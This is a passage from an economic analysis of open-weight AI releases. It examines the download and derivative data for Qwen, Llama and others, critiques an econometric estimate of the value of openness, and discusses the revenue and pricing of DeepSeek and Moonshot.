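With the numbers used above, Dominate is never the best strategy once p exceeds about 0.018, although k can be as high as 0.267. By charging a low fee, the lab would be subsidizing experience that the developer could take to the rival. Above that value of p, the lab switches from Harvest to Defend as k rises and never returns to being very open.

Much of the work developers do on one model seems to carry over to others. Xu and colleagues point to LlamaFactory, a single tool for adapting more than 100 language models. DeepSeek built one of its small R1 models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so a developer who had adapted the Qwen model could reuse much of their setup. But models respond differently to the same instructions, and rewording a prompt can change which of two models does better. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, some respondents said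 their investments in prompts, safeguards and automated workflows had made switching models more expensive.

An experiment could measure k and p. Xu and colleagues suggest randomly assigning similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then asking them to adapt either that model or a rival model to a new task. The amount that practice saves teams on the familiar model is k, and the amount it saves them on the rival model is p. Without such an experiment, the best evidence is how quickly developers have moved between model families.

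### Downloads and derivative models

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. They measured each model family's downloads and the share of new derivative models built on it.

| Family | Highest share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 | Total downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (December 2023) | 4% at most | 124 million (January) |
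| Llama | 44% (August 2024) | 11% | 476 million |
| Qwen | 69% (February 2026) | 69% | 942 million |

Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025. It had a larger share of new derivatives than Llama well before that, after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. DeepSeek had 128 million downloads by January 2026, slightly more than Mistral.

Hugging Face's August 2026 report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, according to Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times the number for Llama, while Google's models had 82,506. Developers were adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) reports that people downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face about 2.045 billion times in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

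Derivative and download counts depend heavily on the method. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 in March, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba also claims 3 billion downloads. eWeek describes this as a running total, but Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes it as the figure for six months. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, found more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand found fewer downloads for the whole Llama family over more than two years.

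These counts don't measure market share. Hugging Face records a download whenever software requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds 24 downloads a day, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 50,000 employees adds one. The counts also leave out use through APIs and downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Many derivatives have hardly any users, so Lambert and Brand included only those with more than five downloads, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

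Downloads are also a poor guide to income because most are of small models, which developers can run on their own machines without paying the lab. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Among the largest models, which developers usually pay a host to run, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

### How quickly developers switch

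Lock-in does not appear to be strong, since Mistral and Llama both lost their leads within about two years, after better models appeared. Llama's share of new derivatives fell by three quarters in the 18 months after August 2024. The decline began while Meta was still publishing new versions, so Meta's abandonment of the family can't be the only cause.

The rate of decline gives a rough idea of what adoption is worth. Suppose a lab earns an extra $100 million a year because developers prefer its models, and this advantage halves every nine months. The extra income would total about $108 million before discounting, equal to 13 months at the starting rate. If the advantage stayed constant forever, it would be worth about $1 billion at a 10% annual discount rate.

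Developers switched models even faster on the request-routing service OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of open-model tokens there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Their data covered only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means no Llama model made the list. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January. By then, a model that the phone maker Xiaomi had released in December had 27.2%.

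OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily developers switch, since the service is designed to make switching easy and attracts people who want to switch. The derivative figures have a similar bias because they cover new projects, whose developers have skills to carry over but no finished product to rebuild. A company that made a Llama derivative in 2024, left it unchanged and still runs a product on it wouldn't appear in those figures.

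Old models seem to remain in use. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western model family at the start of 2026, although Meta had stopped updating it. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022 and none from 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Programmers seem to leave a small model in place once it works. Interconnects expects that undoing Qwen's lead will take a year or more, which is plausible given Qwen's strength in small models.

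Customers may also stay with the same hosting provider. Rai reports that Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. A customer that has moved its data there would have to move it again, as well as change models, to switch to a competitor. RedMonk similarly argues that IBM's consulting clients are more closely tied to IBM if they use its Granite models than if they use another company's.

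Old models that stay in use help a lab only if it can earn something from their users. Alibaba and IBM can earn money from them through their services, but Meta gets little from a company that still runs Llama 3.1 on its own machines. For most labs, the evidence supports valuing lock-in from a new release at about one year's benefit. A lab that is also its customers' main host might reasonably claim several years' benefit.

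### Putting a price on goodwill

Developers who switch easily can also switch back, so a lab benefits when they are willing to try each new model. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Labs that stop improving their models soon lose users to labs that publish often.

Goodwill should therefore raise a new model's early downloads. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. After a week, one of the medium-sized Qwen3.5 models had 10.4 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model, which fits the idea that developers were waiting for it. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 19.2 times as many. OpenAI had not released a large language model's weights since GPT-2, but ChatGPT had already made the company famous. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed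 below the tenth-placed model throughout the period they tracked, despite the attention R1 had brought DeepSeek.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, include goodwill in a model of how open a lab chooses to make its AI model. As the lab opens its model, it gives up part of its share of the revenue in exchange for a reputational gain, ε, which they set between 0 and 1. They find that labs with better models generally prefer to stay closed even when ε is fairly high, because those models earn a lot without outside improvements. They don't estimate ε from data.

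One way to estimate the value of goodwill is to ask what the lab would have to spend on marketing to win the same developers. It could buy advertising, give away API credits or pay staff to help people get started. Let n be the number of extra developers who try the next model because of the open release, a the cost of winning each one by marketing, and v the profit that each can be expected to bring. The goodwill is then worth about

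$$V = n \times \min(a, v)$$

The formula uses the smaller of a and v because a sensible lab wouldn't pay more for a developer than that developer will bring in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release attracts 50,000 extra developers, and that winning them by marketing would cost $200 each, or $10 million in total. If one in fifty becomes a customer, and each customer brings $5,000 of profit, the average developer is worth $100. The goodwill is then worth $5 million, and a lab that had spent $10 million on marketing would have lost half of it.

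The hardest quantity to estimate is n. Download counts don't show how many people are involved, and many of those people would have tried the next model anyway. OpenAI's experience suggests that n is small for a lab that is already famous, but it may be much larger for a start-up that few foreign developers had heard of. The cost a is also uncertain, because advertising wins over the most receptive developers first and the rest are harder to persuade. Money can't buy some kinds of goodwill. Free credits can get an engineer to test a model, but they are unlikely to get her to spend her weekends fixing its software.

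As before, v must exclude any hosting fees already in the lab's service revenue. The lab may be able to keep most of its goodwill while withholding its best model. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Alibaba has since published a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under a standard open-source licence, restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, and kept Qwen4-Max closed. If small models are enough to keep developers interested, a payer who still lets Alibaba release them would owe it little for lost goodwill.

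## A statistical estimate from labs' openness choices

In *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026), University of Florida economists Jamison and Yu try to infer the value of openness from labs' own decisions, since adoption counts can't supply it. They assume that a lab makes a model more open until a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in, so the return can be inferred from the cost. They divide the return into a short-run part, which comes from people adopting the current model, and a long-run part, which comes from outside developers' work helping the lab train a better model later.

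Their data cover 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They measure adoption by counting each model's derivatives on Hugging Face each month. The average is 23 and the median is 8, so a few popular models account for much of the total. Quality is a score between 0 and 1 from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The highest score in the data is 0.575, and the median is 0.169.

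No standard measure of openness existed, so they built an index from the labs' documentation. Each model gets 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of six features, and its openness is the average:

- Weights: whether anyone can download them.
- Licence: 1 for a standard open-source licence, 0.5 for a custom commercial one, and 0 for one that allows only non-commercial research.
- Data: how much the lab discloses about what it trained the model on.
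- Architecture: how fully the lab describes the model's design.
- Fine-tuning: how easily outsiders can train the model further on ordinary hardware.
- Inference: how easily outsiders can run it with common software and without extreme hardware.

Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B scores 0.92 and Mistral-Large-2411 scores 0.42. The average is 0.76.

### Three equations

The adoption equation describes which models developers build on. If s_j is model j's share of the market and s_0 is the share of developers who choose none of the models in the sample, then

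$$\ln\frac{s_j}{s_0} = a\,q_j + \beta\,o_j + \gamma\,q_j o_j + \dots$$

where q_j is the model's quality and o_j its openness. The number β gives the effect of openness on a model of zero quality, and γ shows how that effect changes as quality rises. The remaining terms allow for the API price, whether the lab tuned the model to follow instructions, the previous month's derivatives, the lab and the month.

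The quality equation links adoption to the lab's next model:

$$q'_j = \rho\,q_j + \theta\,E_j + \lambda \ln Z_j + \text{chance}$$

Here q'_j is the next model's quality, E_j is the number of derivatives of the current model, and Z_j is the next model's size in parameters. θ measures the spillover, the help that a lab gets from outsiders. Developers who adapt a model find its faults and often publish training methods and data, which the lab can use to train the successor.

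The optimality condition sets the return from a little more openness equal to its cost:

$$\phi X_j + \nu\,\delta\,\theta\,q'_j X_j = \kappa\,o_j$$

X_j, from the adoption equation, is the number of extra adopters per unit of openness. Each adopter is worth φ to the lab now, for example as a possible customer for paid services, so φX_j is the short-run return. The long-run return comes from the same adopters improving the next model. Each improves it by θ, the lab values a unit of improvement at νq'_j, and δ discounts that value for the months in between. The cost on the right rises with openness because rivals can copy more. Jamison and Yu also allowed for an extra cost to labs near the frontier, an idea also in Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), but estimated it to be close to zero.

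### The estimates

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of quality on adoption (a) | 11.111 | 2.599 |
| Effect of openness on adoption (β) | 6.453 | 1.064 |
| Interaction of quality and openness (γ) | −14.923 | 2.883 |
| Persistence of quality (ρ) | 0.514 | 0.025 |
| Spillover per derivative (θ) | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Short-run value per adopter (φ) | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| Long-run value of quality (ν) | 1,724 | 209 |

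The estimated effect of openness on adoption is 6.453 − 14.923q, where q is the model's quality, so it is positive below a quality of about 0.43 and negative above it. Replacing a custom licence with a standard one adds 0.5 to one of the six scores in the openness index, which raises the index by 0.083. For a model of median quality, this would raise the ratio of derivatives to developers who choose no model in the sample by about 39%. For the best model in the data, it would lower the ratio by 16%. Jamison and Yu suggest that better models need more computing power than most developers have, so people use them through a cloud service and gain less from openness.

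Leading open models have since passed 0.43, at least nominally. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the top three at 52 to 54 out of 100 in April 2026. A score of 0.43 in the older data may not correspond to 43 today, because the firm revises its index, which had reached version 5.0 by November according to Raschka (2026). If it does correspond, the equation implies that all three models would have attracted more developers with worse licences and less documentation.

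The spillover estimate implies that 100 more derivatives are associated with a rise of 0.05 in the next model's quality, almost a third of the median score. The estimated effect of size in the same equation is λ = 0.0335, so a lab would have to make its next model about 4.4 times as large to get the same improvement. If a training run cost $10 million (an invented figure) and the cost rose in proportion to size, the larger model would cost about $34 million more. Each derivative would then be worth about $340,000 to the lab, which is implausibly high for all but a few.

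Jamison and Yu conclude from the optimality condition that the short-run benefits of openness cover less than half of its current cost, and that labs must therefore expect most of the return later. Their estimates imply a long-run return about seven times the short-run return at the sample averages.

The paper also estimates the short-run value separately for four labs. Alibaba's is 0.622 per adopter, the only one that differs significantly from zero, which is plausible given its cloud business. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral are 0.379, 0.069 and 0.031. DeepSeek's is very uncertain, with a range from −0.19 to 1.70, so its true short-run value could be larger than Alibaba's.

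### Every model already has public weights

All 95 models get full marks for weights, so that feature can't explain why developers adopt one model more than another. The coefficient of 6.453 instead measures how adoption changes when a model that is already downloadable has a better licence, fuller documentation or lower hardware requirements. Someone who wants to pay a lab to withhold weights needs to know the effect of publishing them at all, which can't be estimated from a sample where every model's weights are public.

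Adding closed models to the data alone wouldn't solve this, because outsiders can't upload derivatives of a model whose weights they don't have. GPT-5 would appear to have no adopters, no matter how many developers paid to use it.

The index also partly measures model size. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and gets 0 for fine-tuning and 0.5 for inference, presumably because few people have the hardware. Small models score higher on both. The adoption equation has no term for size, although the API price captures some of it. Lambert and Brand found that small models account for most downloads on Hugging Face, so some of the apparent effect of openness may come from developers choosing models that fit on their machines.

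The equation also supports this suspicion in another way. The effect of quality on adoption is 11.111 − 14.923o, which reaches zero when openness is 0.745, just below the sample average. For a model of average openness, then, higher quality brings no additional derivatives, and at the median openness of 0.867 it brings fewer. This is probably because better models are larger and harder to adapt, since developers surely don't prefer worse ones. The result also weakens the paper's account of the long-run return, in which better models attract more developers, who then help to improve the next generation.

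Some of the scores look wrong by the paper's own rules. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that should score 1, but the paper gives it 0.5. Llama-3.2-3B gets 1 for its licence but should get 0.5, because Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is a custom licence with Meta's usual limit on use by very large companies. Each error changes a model's openness score by 0.083, nearly half of the sample's standard deviation. The paper lists scores by feature for ten models, including these two.

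Reading β as causal also requires assuming that a lab's decision about openness doesn't depend on how popular the model turns out to be. Jamison and Yu argue that a lab decides long before it knows this, because training and safety work take months, and that it can't reverse the decision afterwards. But a lab can change a licence shortly before release, and Meta sold Muse Spark 1.2 through its API before publishing the weights, so it could see demand first.

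### Derivatives are a poor count of developers

The paper treats every derivative as a developer who might help the lab. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports 18 derivatives made directly from one of IBM's Granite models. Five were versions that someone had trained further. The other 13 were quantizations, copies compressed to run on cheaper machines, and IBM probably learned little from these. One person can also upload many derivatives. Lambert and Brand leave out compressed copies repackaged for personal computers, but Jamison and Yu describe no such filter.

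Many real derivatives are also missing, since fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face list the model they came from, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). If people who build on one lab's models list the original less often than people who build on another's, the data will show differences in adoption that don't exist.

A model's age could also distort the adoption estimates. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that most models' monthly fine-tuning counts follow a predictable path after release. The adoption equation has no term for age, though the previous month's count may capture part of its effect.

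The spillover estimate has a more serious problem, because the quality equation controls for fixed differences between labs but not for the date. From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face grew and every lab's models improved. Later models would therefore have had more derivatives and better successors even if outsiders had contributed nothing. The estimate uses 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10% level. Its standard error is also unreliable because it treats each lab as one group, and there are at most five groups.

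The effect of each additional derivative must also shrink at larger scales, with the thousandth adding much less to a successor's quality than the tenth. No model in the data used for the quality equation has more than 178 derivatives. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba's claimed 300,000 derivatives are spread over more than 460 Qwen models, or about 650 per model. If each one added 0.0005, they would raise the quality of the average successor by 0.33, more than half of the best score in the sample.

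### Where the costs come from

The optimality condition has three unknowns: the short-run value φ, the long-run value ν and the cost κ. Jamison and Yu have no data on what openness costs a lab. Solving for all three unknowns together gave unstable results, so they estimated them in two steps.

In the first step, they assume that each adopter is worth 2.5 to the lab in the short run and that the lab ignores the long run. They then find that a cost of κ = 105.41 best explains the openness in the data. In the second step, they hold this cost fixed and estimate φ and ν. The estimated short-run value is 0.03, about one eightieth of the 2.5 they assumed to get the cost. They tried feeding the new value back into the first step and repeating the process, but the results didn't converge.

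The assumed 2.5 also sets the scale of everything else. Jamison and Yu repeated the procedure with two other values:

| Assumed value per adopter | Cost (κ) | Estimated short-run value (φ) | Estimated long-run value (ν) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00155 | 0.0000009 | 0.046 |
| 2.5 | 105.41 | 0.0303 | 1,724 |
| 5 | 210.87 | 0.0606 | 3,449 |

Doubling the assumption from 2.5 to 5 should double every result, and it does. If the value of an adopter and the cost of openness both double, the lab's best choice doesn't change, so the data can't distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, an assumption of 1 should give a cost of about 42, but the reported cost is about 27,000 times smaller. Most likely, the computer's search stopped at a poor solution in that run. Jamison and Yu attribute the difference to scale and report that the long-run part remains larger in all three cases.

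The estimated returns are also far below the costs they are supposed to equal. At the full-sample averages, one more unit of openness would bring in about 2 in the short run and 16 in the long run, against a cost of 80. There is a lot of variation around these averages, and the second step uses only 324 of the 475 monthly observations. Even so, a gap that large suggests the condition describes labs' choices badly.

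The estimation leaves out observations for which the calibrated best choice is no openness or complete openness. That should exclude every model with a quality above 0.43, because openness is unprofitable for them under the adoption equation. The estimates of φ and ν would then come entirely from weaker models, although a payer would most want a lab to withhold the strongest ones.

Jamison and Yu tested their method on simulated labs with a short-run value of 2.5 and a long-run value of 50,000, and it recovered 2.498 and 50,011. This result is reassuring only about the arithmetic, because they supplied the true cost of openness and the simulated labs chose exactly as the theory requires.

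### What counts as long-run value

The paper infers the long-run return from the assumption that labs choose the most profitable level of openness, rather than observing it in later revenue. If the short-run return doesn't cover the cost of openness, the paper's model attributes the rest to the long-run return because it includes no other source. A lab that opened its models by mistake, or because its chief executive believes in openness, would therefore appear to have a large long-run return. Such a belief raises the lab's price, as Zuckerberg's may, but it has nothing to do with improving the lab's next model.

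The split between the short-run and long-run terms rests on even less evidence. In the optimality condition, the long-run term is the short-run term multiplied by the quality of the next model and a few constants, so the method can separate the two only by whether labs with better next models were also more open. Alibaba's openness score rose from 0.83 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B while its models improved. A general move towards standard licences would produce the same pattern in the data as labs choosing openness for its long-run gains.

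It is still plausible that if open release brings any return, most of it comes later. Labs earn little from people who run free weights on their own machines, and the paper finds a clear short-run return only for Alibaba. A lab with little income from its open models might therefore still want a large payment to stop publishing. The estimate of ν doesn't help set that payment, because it is in the same arbitrary units as the assumed 2.5.

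### Data that would give a value in money

A better study would include closed models and measure use in a way that applies to both open and closed ones, such as tokens processed or money spent. Some measures of openness already include closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, for example, gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 6 out of 100 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 a score of 89. The index covers both the availability of weights and the disclosure of data and methods, according to Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*. The analyst would have to treat these as separate variables, because a lab can publish weights and disclose little else. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta have all released weights, but they came in the bottom half of companies in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

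Market prices around open and closed releases haven't produced a usable estimate of what a lab gains from openness. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compares 23 open releases with 24 closed ones. Yields on long-term US government bonds rose by about 0.1 percentage points around open releases and fell by about as much around closed ones. But bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so they don't show a lab's gains. The paper's results for US technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion.

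The most useful figures are in the labs' own accounts. Moonshot and Meta both sold a model through an API before publishing its weights, so each could compare its daily income from each customer before and after the release. If a lab's API income fell from $10 million to $7 million a month because of the release, and the loss lasted a year, openness would have cost it $36 million. That figure could replace the cost that Jamison and Yu had to derive from an assumption. Records of which new customers had first used the free weights would give the short-run return in dollars. For the long-run return, the lab's engineers would need to list the outside methods, data and bug reports that went into the next model, and estimate what producing them in-house would have cost.

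## Selling services and licences around free weights

A lab that gives its weights away can still sell access to the model through its own API, or subscriptions to a chatbot or coding tool built on it. It can also charge companies for help running the model on their own machines, and collect licence fees from companies that host it for others. Popular releases may help the lab raise money from investors on better terms. Closed labs have most of these sources of income too, so an open lab's revenue doesn't show how much it gains from releasing its weights.

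Competing hosts limit what the lab can charge. Suppose that a million tokens cost a host c_h to produce, and that the licence gives the lab a share s of the host's revenue. Competition pushes the host's price down to about c_h/(1−s), at which the part it keeps just covers its costs. The lab can charge a little more than this, by an amount b, if customers prefer to buy from the model's maker. If the lab's own cost is c_l, its profit per million tokens is at most

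$$\pi = \frac{c_h}{1-s} + b - c_l$$

Rival models may push the price even lower. The lab makes no profit if the licence is free, its costs are the same as other hosts', and customers don't care whom they buy from. To make a profit, it has to run the model more cheaply than other hosts, charge them for the licence, or offer a service that customers will pay extra for. DeepSeek relies mostly on low costs, Moonshot is turning to licence fees, and Mistral sells to customers who want more than an API.

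When another company hosts a lab's model, the lab doesn't have to buy chips to serve those users. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) argues that Chinese labs moved much of their running costs onto Western cloud firms this way. But those firms also keep what the users pay, unless the licence gives the lab a share.

### DeepSeek's theoretical and actual revenue

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of running its V3 and R1 models. The chips cost $87,072 and the theoretical revenue was $562,027. The profit would have been 545% of the cost, or 84.5% of the revenue, the usual basis for reporting a margin.

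Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the assumptions. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip, which implies about 1,800 chips running all day. It also priced every token as if the customer had used R1, which cost $2.19 per million output tokens and $0.55 per million input tokens, or $0.14 if the system had recently processed the same text. But V3 was much cheaper, people who used the website or app paid nothing, and the API had a night-time discount.

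DeepSeek earned far less than the $562,027 a day that ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats as its average revenue. At that rate, it would have earned $205 million in a year. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reports revenue of $70.7 million for the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the total for 2025. That puts 2025 revenue at about $7 million, or 3% of the $205 million. At the February level of use, the chips alone would have cost $32 million over the year.

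The API is now profitable. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). The whole company's gross margin was 44.6%, presumably because the free chatbot costs money to run and brings in no revenue. DeepSeek still made a net loss of 715 million yuan, or about $106 million.

The closed labs' gross margins are similar. OpenAI's was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's was 40% in 2025, with a forecast of 63% for 2026. These margins cover whole companies, so the comparable DeepSeek figure is 44.6%, not 82.9%. Publishing weights hasn't left DeepSeek with an unusually low margin, but the closed labs sell far more. In August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) was above $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion. DeepSeek's had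 been between $400 million and $500 million in July. Keeping V4 closed would hardly have raised DeepSeek's revenue to $65 billion, so most of the difference must come from the closed labs' stronger models, more chips and richer customers.

Annualized figures can mislead when a business is growing fast. A rate of $400 million a year is $33 million a month, nearly half of what DeepSeek took in over the seven months. Either its revenue rose steeply in early summer or the two reported figures cover different things. An estimate of what the lab would lose by closing its weights should start from money it has received.

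### What Liang told investors

Much of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's pricing comes from a leaked transcript. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors for almost four hours in May 2026, and a PDF of his remarks spread online in July. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has not confirmed the PDF is authentic. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), which reproduces the text, warns that speech-recognition software produced the transcript, that an AI tidied it, and that names and numbers may be wrong. 虎嗅网's editors had no recording to check it against.

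There is still good reason to think the transcript is genuine. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed both the meeting and the content. elsewhere别处发生, which published *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), had collected 52 similar remarks from several sources over the previous month. ChinaTalk reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round, which would be an odd reaction to a forgery.

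Liang told the investors that openness had no effect on DeepSeek's business model because of how the company set prices. DeepSeek charges enough for newly bought machines to pay for themselves in ten months. He equated this with a sixfold profit, which fits machines that last five years, or sixty months. Over three years, the other lifespan he mentioned, the machines would earn back 3.6 times their price. He thought even Alibaba and Tencent had costs several times higher than DeepSeek's because they lacked its optimizations, so no other host could make money at DeepSeek's price. But if DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, another company could offer the model at twenty times those costs and take its customers.

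Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, points out that a sixfold profit is close to the 545% that DeepSeek had published. This is some evidence that the transcript is accurate, but the match may be partly luck, because one figure measures cost by the rent for a chip and the other by the purchase price of a machine.

DeepSeek's models have carried the MIT licence since R1, so companies can run them on their own machines without paying the lab. Its business income therefore comes from its API. Liang said the API took very little effort to run, with a few people maintaining it and no sales team or customer service. In the Q&A translated by The Low Down, he hoped for a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. He added that API sales could support a listed company even if the technology stopped improving.

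Liang's claim that openness costs DeepSeek nothing holds only if a closed DeepSeek would charge the same prices. He also told the investors that doubling the price would nearly double revenue, because customers would use almost as many tokens. A closed DeepSeek might therefore charge much more.

Suppose open release brings in a fifth of DeepSeek's API customers. At a margin of 82.9%, every $100 of revenue yields $82.90 of profit. If the lab closed its models and lost a fifth of its sales, it would have $80 of revenue at the old prices and $13.70 of costs. Raising prices by about 21% would restore the $82.90 profit. If Liang was right about demand, a closed DeepSeek could do that easily, unless cheap models from other labs prevented it. Open release could then reduce the API business's profit even though it attracts many customers.

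On 17 August DeepSeek raised the output price of V4-Pro, its flagship model, from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times (张, *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*). By September DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, more than double the earlier rate. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes the growth to the price rise and the models' continued popularity. Customers didn't leave in large numbers, which supports Liang's view of demand.

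The increase also took DeepSeek's prices beyond the limit Liang had described. A gross margin of 82.9% means that the API's revenue was 5.8 times its direct costs, close to his sixfold limit. If costs haven't changed, V4-Pro's output now sells for roughly 13 times its cost at quiet times and 27 times at peak. Other hosts therefore have much more room to undercut DeepSeek. If they don't, it may be because few of them have spare chips or because customers trust DeepSeek's own service.

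Liang's reasons for restraint have little to do with this year's profit. He expected AI to become such a large part of the economy that no firm could keep the gains to itself, and thought a firm that tried would meet resistance. He thought DeepSeek would improve its chances of building artificial general intelligence by limiting its own share. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said that even DeepSeek's strongest model would be open, because he saw no benefit in closing it. An offer to replace DeepSeek's lost API income would therefore compensate Liang for something he doesn't think he would lose. The payment would have to make up for what he thinks openness does for the lab's main goal, including its effect on staff.

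Liang's restraint on prices, at least, lasted only about three months after the meeting. DeepSeek had spent 11 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) on computing in the first seven months of the year, compared with 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025. That exceeds the $1 billion in annual revenue that Liang had told investors would cover all of the lab's costs, including research. His estimate no longer holds unless much of the money went on chips that will last for years. With costs this high, DeepSeek may become more willing to consider an offer.

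### Moonshot's revenue and its fee for hosts

Moonshot earns money from subscriptions to its Kimi assistant and from its API. Its revenue and valuation rose quickly in 2026, according to figures in 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* and other reports.

| Date | Latest main model | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | K2 series | | About $4.3 billion |
| Early March 2026 | K2.5 (January) | $100 million | |
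| April 2026 | K2.6 (April) | $200 million | |
| May 2026 | K2.6 | | Over $20 billion |
| June 2026 | K2.6 | $300 million | |
| July 2026 | K3 (July) | | $35 billion |
| October 2026 | K3 | | About $50 billion |

The April revenue figure is from *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), and the October valuation is from Kitson’s *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026). News of the $300 million figure spread widely in July, around the launch of K3, but Moonshot had reached it in June, so K3 contributed nothing to the tripling of revenue between March and June.

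LatePost explains that "ARR", the usual label for such figures, has two meanings. Annual recurring revenue traditionally counts subscriptions, which are fairly predictable. An annual run rate takes all recent income, including one-off projects, and scales it up to a year. ARR can differ greatly from the money a firm has received. MiniMax, for example, had revenue of $117 million in the first half of 2026 and an ARR of more than $800 million in August.

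K3's launch gives a rare hint of how much demand depends on the weights. On 18 July, the day after the launch, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote that recurring revenue from businesses had multiplied and had just grown by a record amount in one day. Moonshot didn't publish the weights until 27 July, so those businesses must have wanted the model itself. Some may have been reassured by the promise of weights, or have known Moonshot from its earlier open models, but a closed K3 would surely have won many of the same customers.

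Moonshot then had more customers than its chips could serve, so it stopped accepting new subscribers for a time to keep serving existing ones. A lab loses no revenue when a customer it can't serve goes to another host, so a shortage of chips reduces the revenue it loses by releasing weights openly. If the host pays a fee, Moonshot also earns money from a customer it couldn't serve itself.

The K3 licence makes large hosts negotiate a fee with Moonshot. The licence for its predecessor, K2, required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". Willison (2026) quotes the new clause in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A firm that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the firm and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. This threshold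 counts all revenue, whether or not it comes from K3, so the clause covers every large cloud firm, however little it uses K3 commercially.

In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies still had to agree on the split, access to data, and how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud firms, and Alibaba was seeking such agreements for its new open model. American officials had accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model and threatened to put the company on a trade blacklist, which could prevent any deal with the large clouds.

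A 30% fee would raise the lowest price hosts can afford to charge. If running K3 costs a host $7 per million tokens, the host has to charge at least $10 to break even after paying Moonshot $3. Moonshot can then charge $10 without being undercut. If its own running costs are also $7, it makes $3 whether the customer uses its API or the host's. Without the fee, competition could push the price down to $7 and leave Moonshot with no profit.

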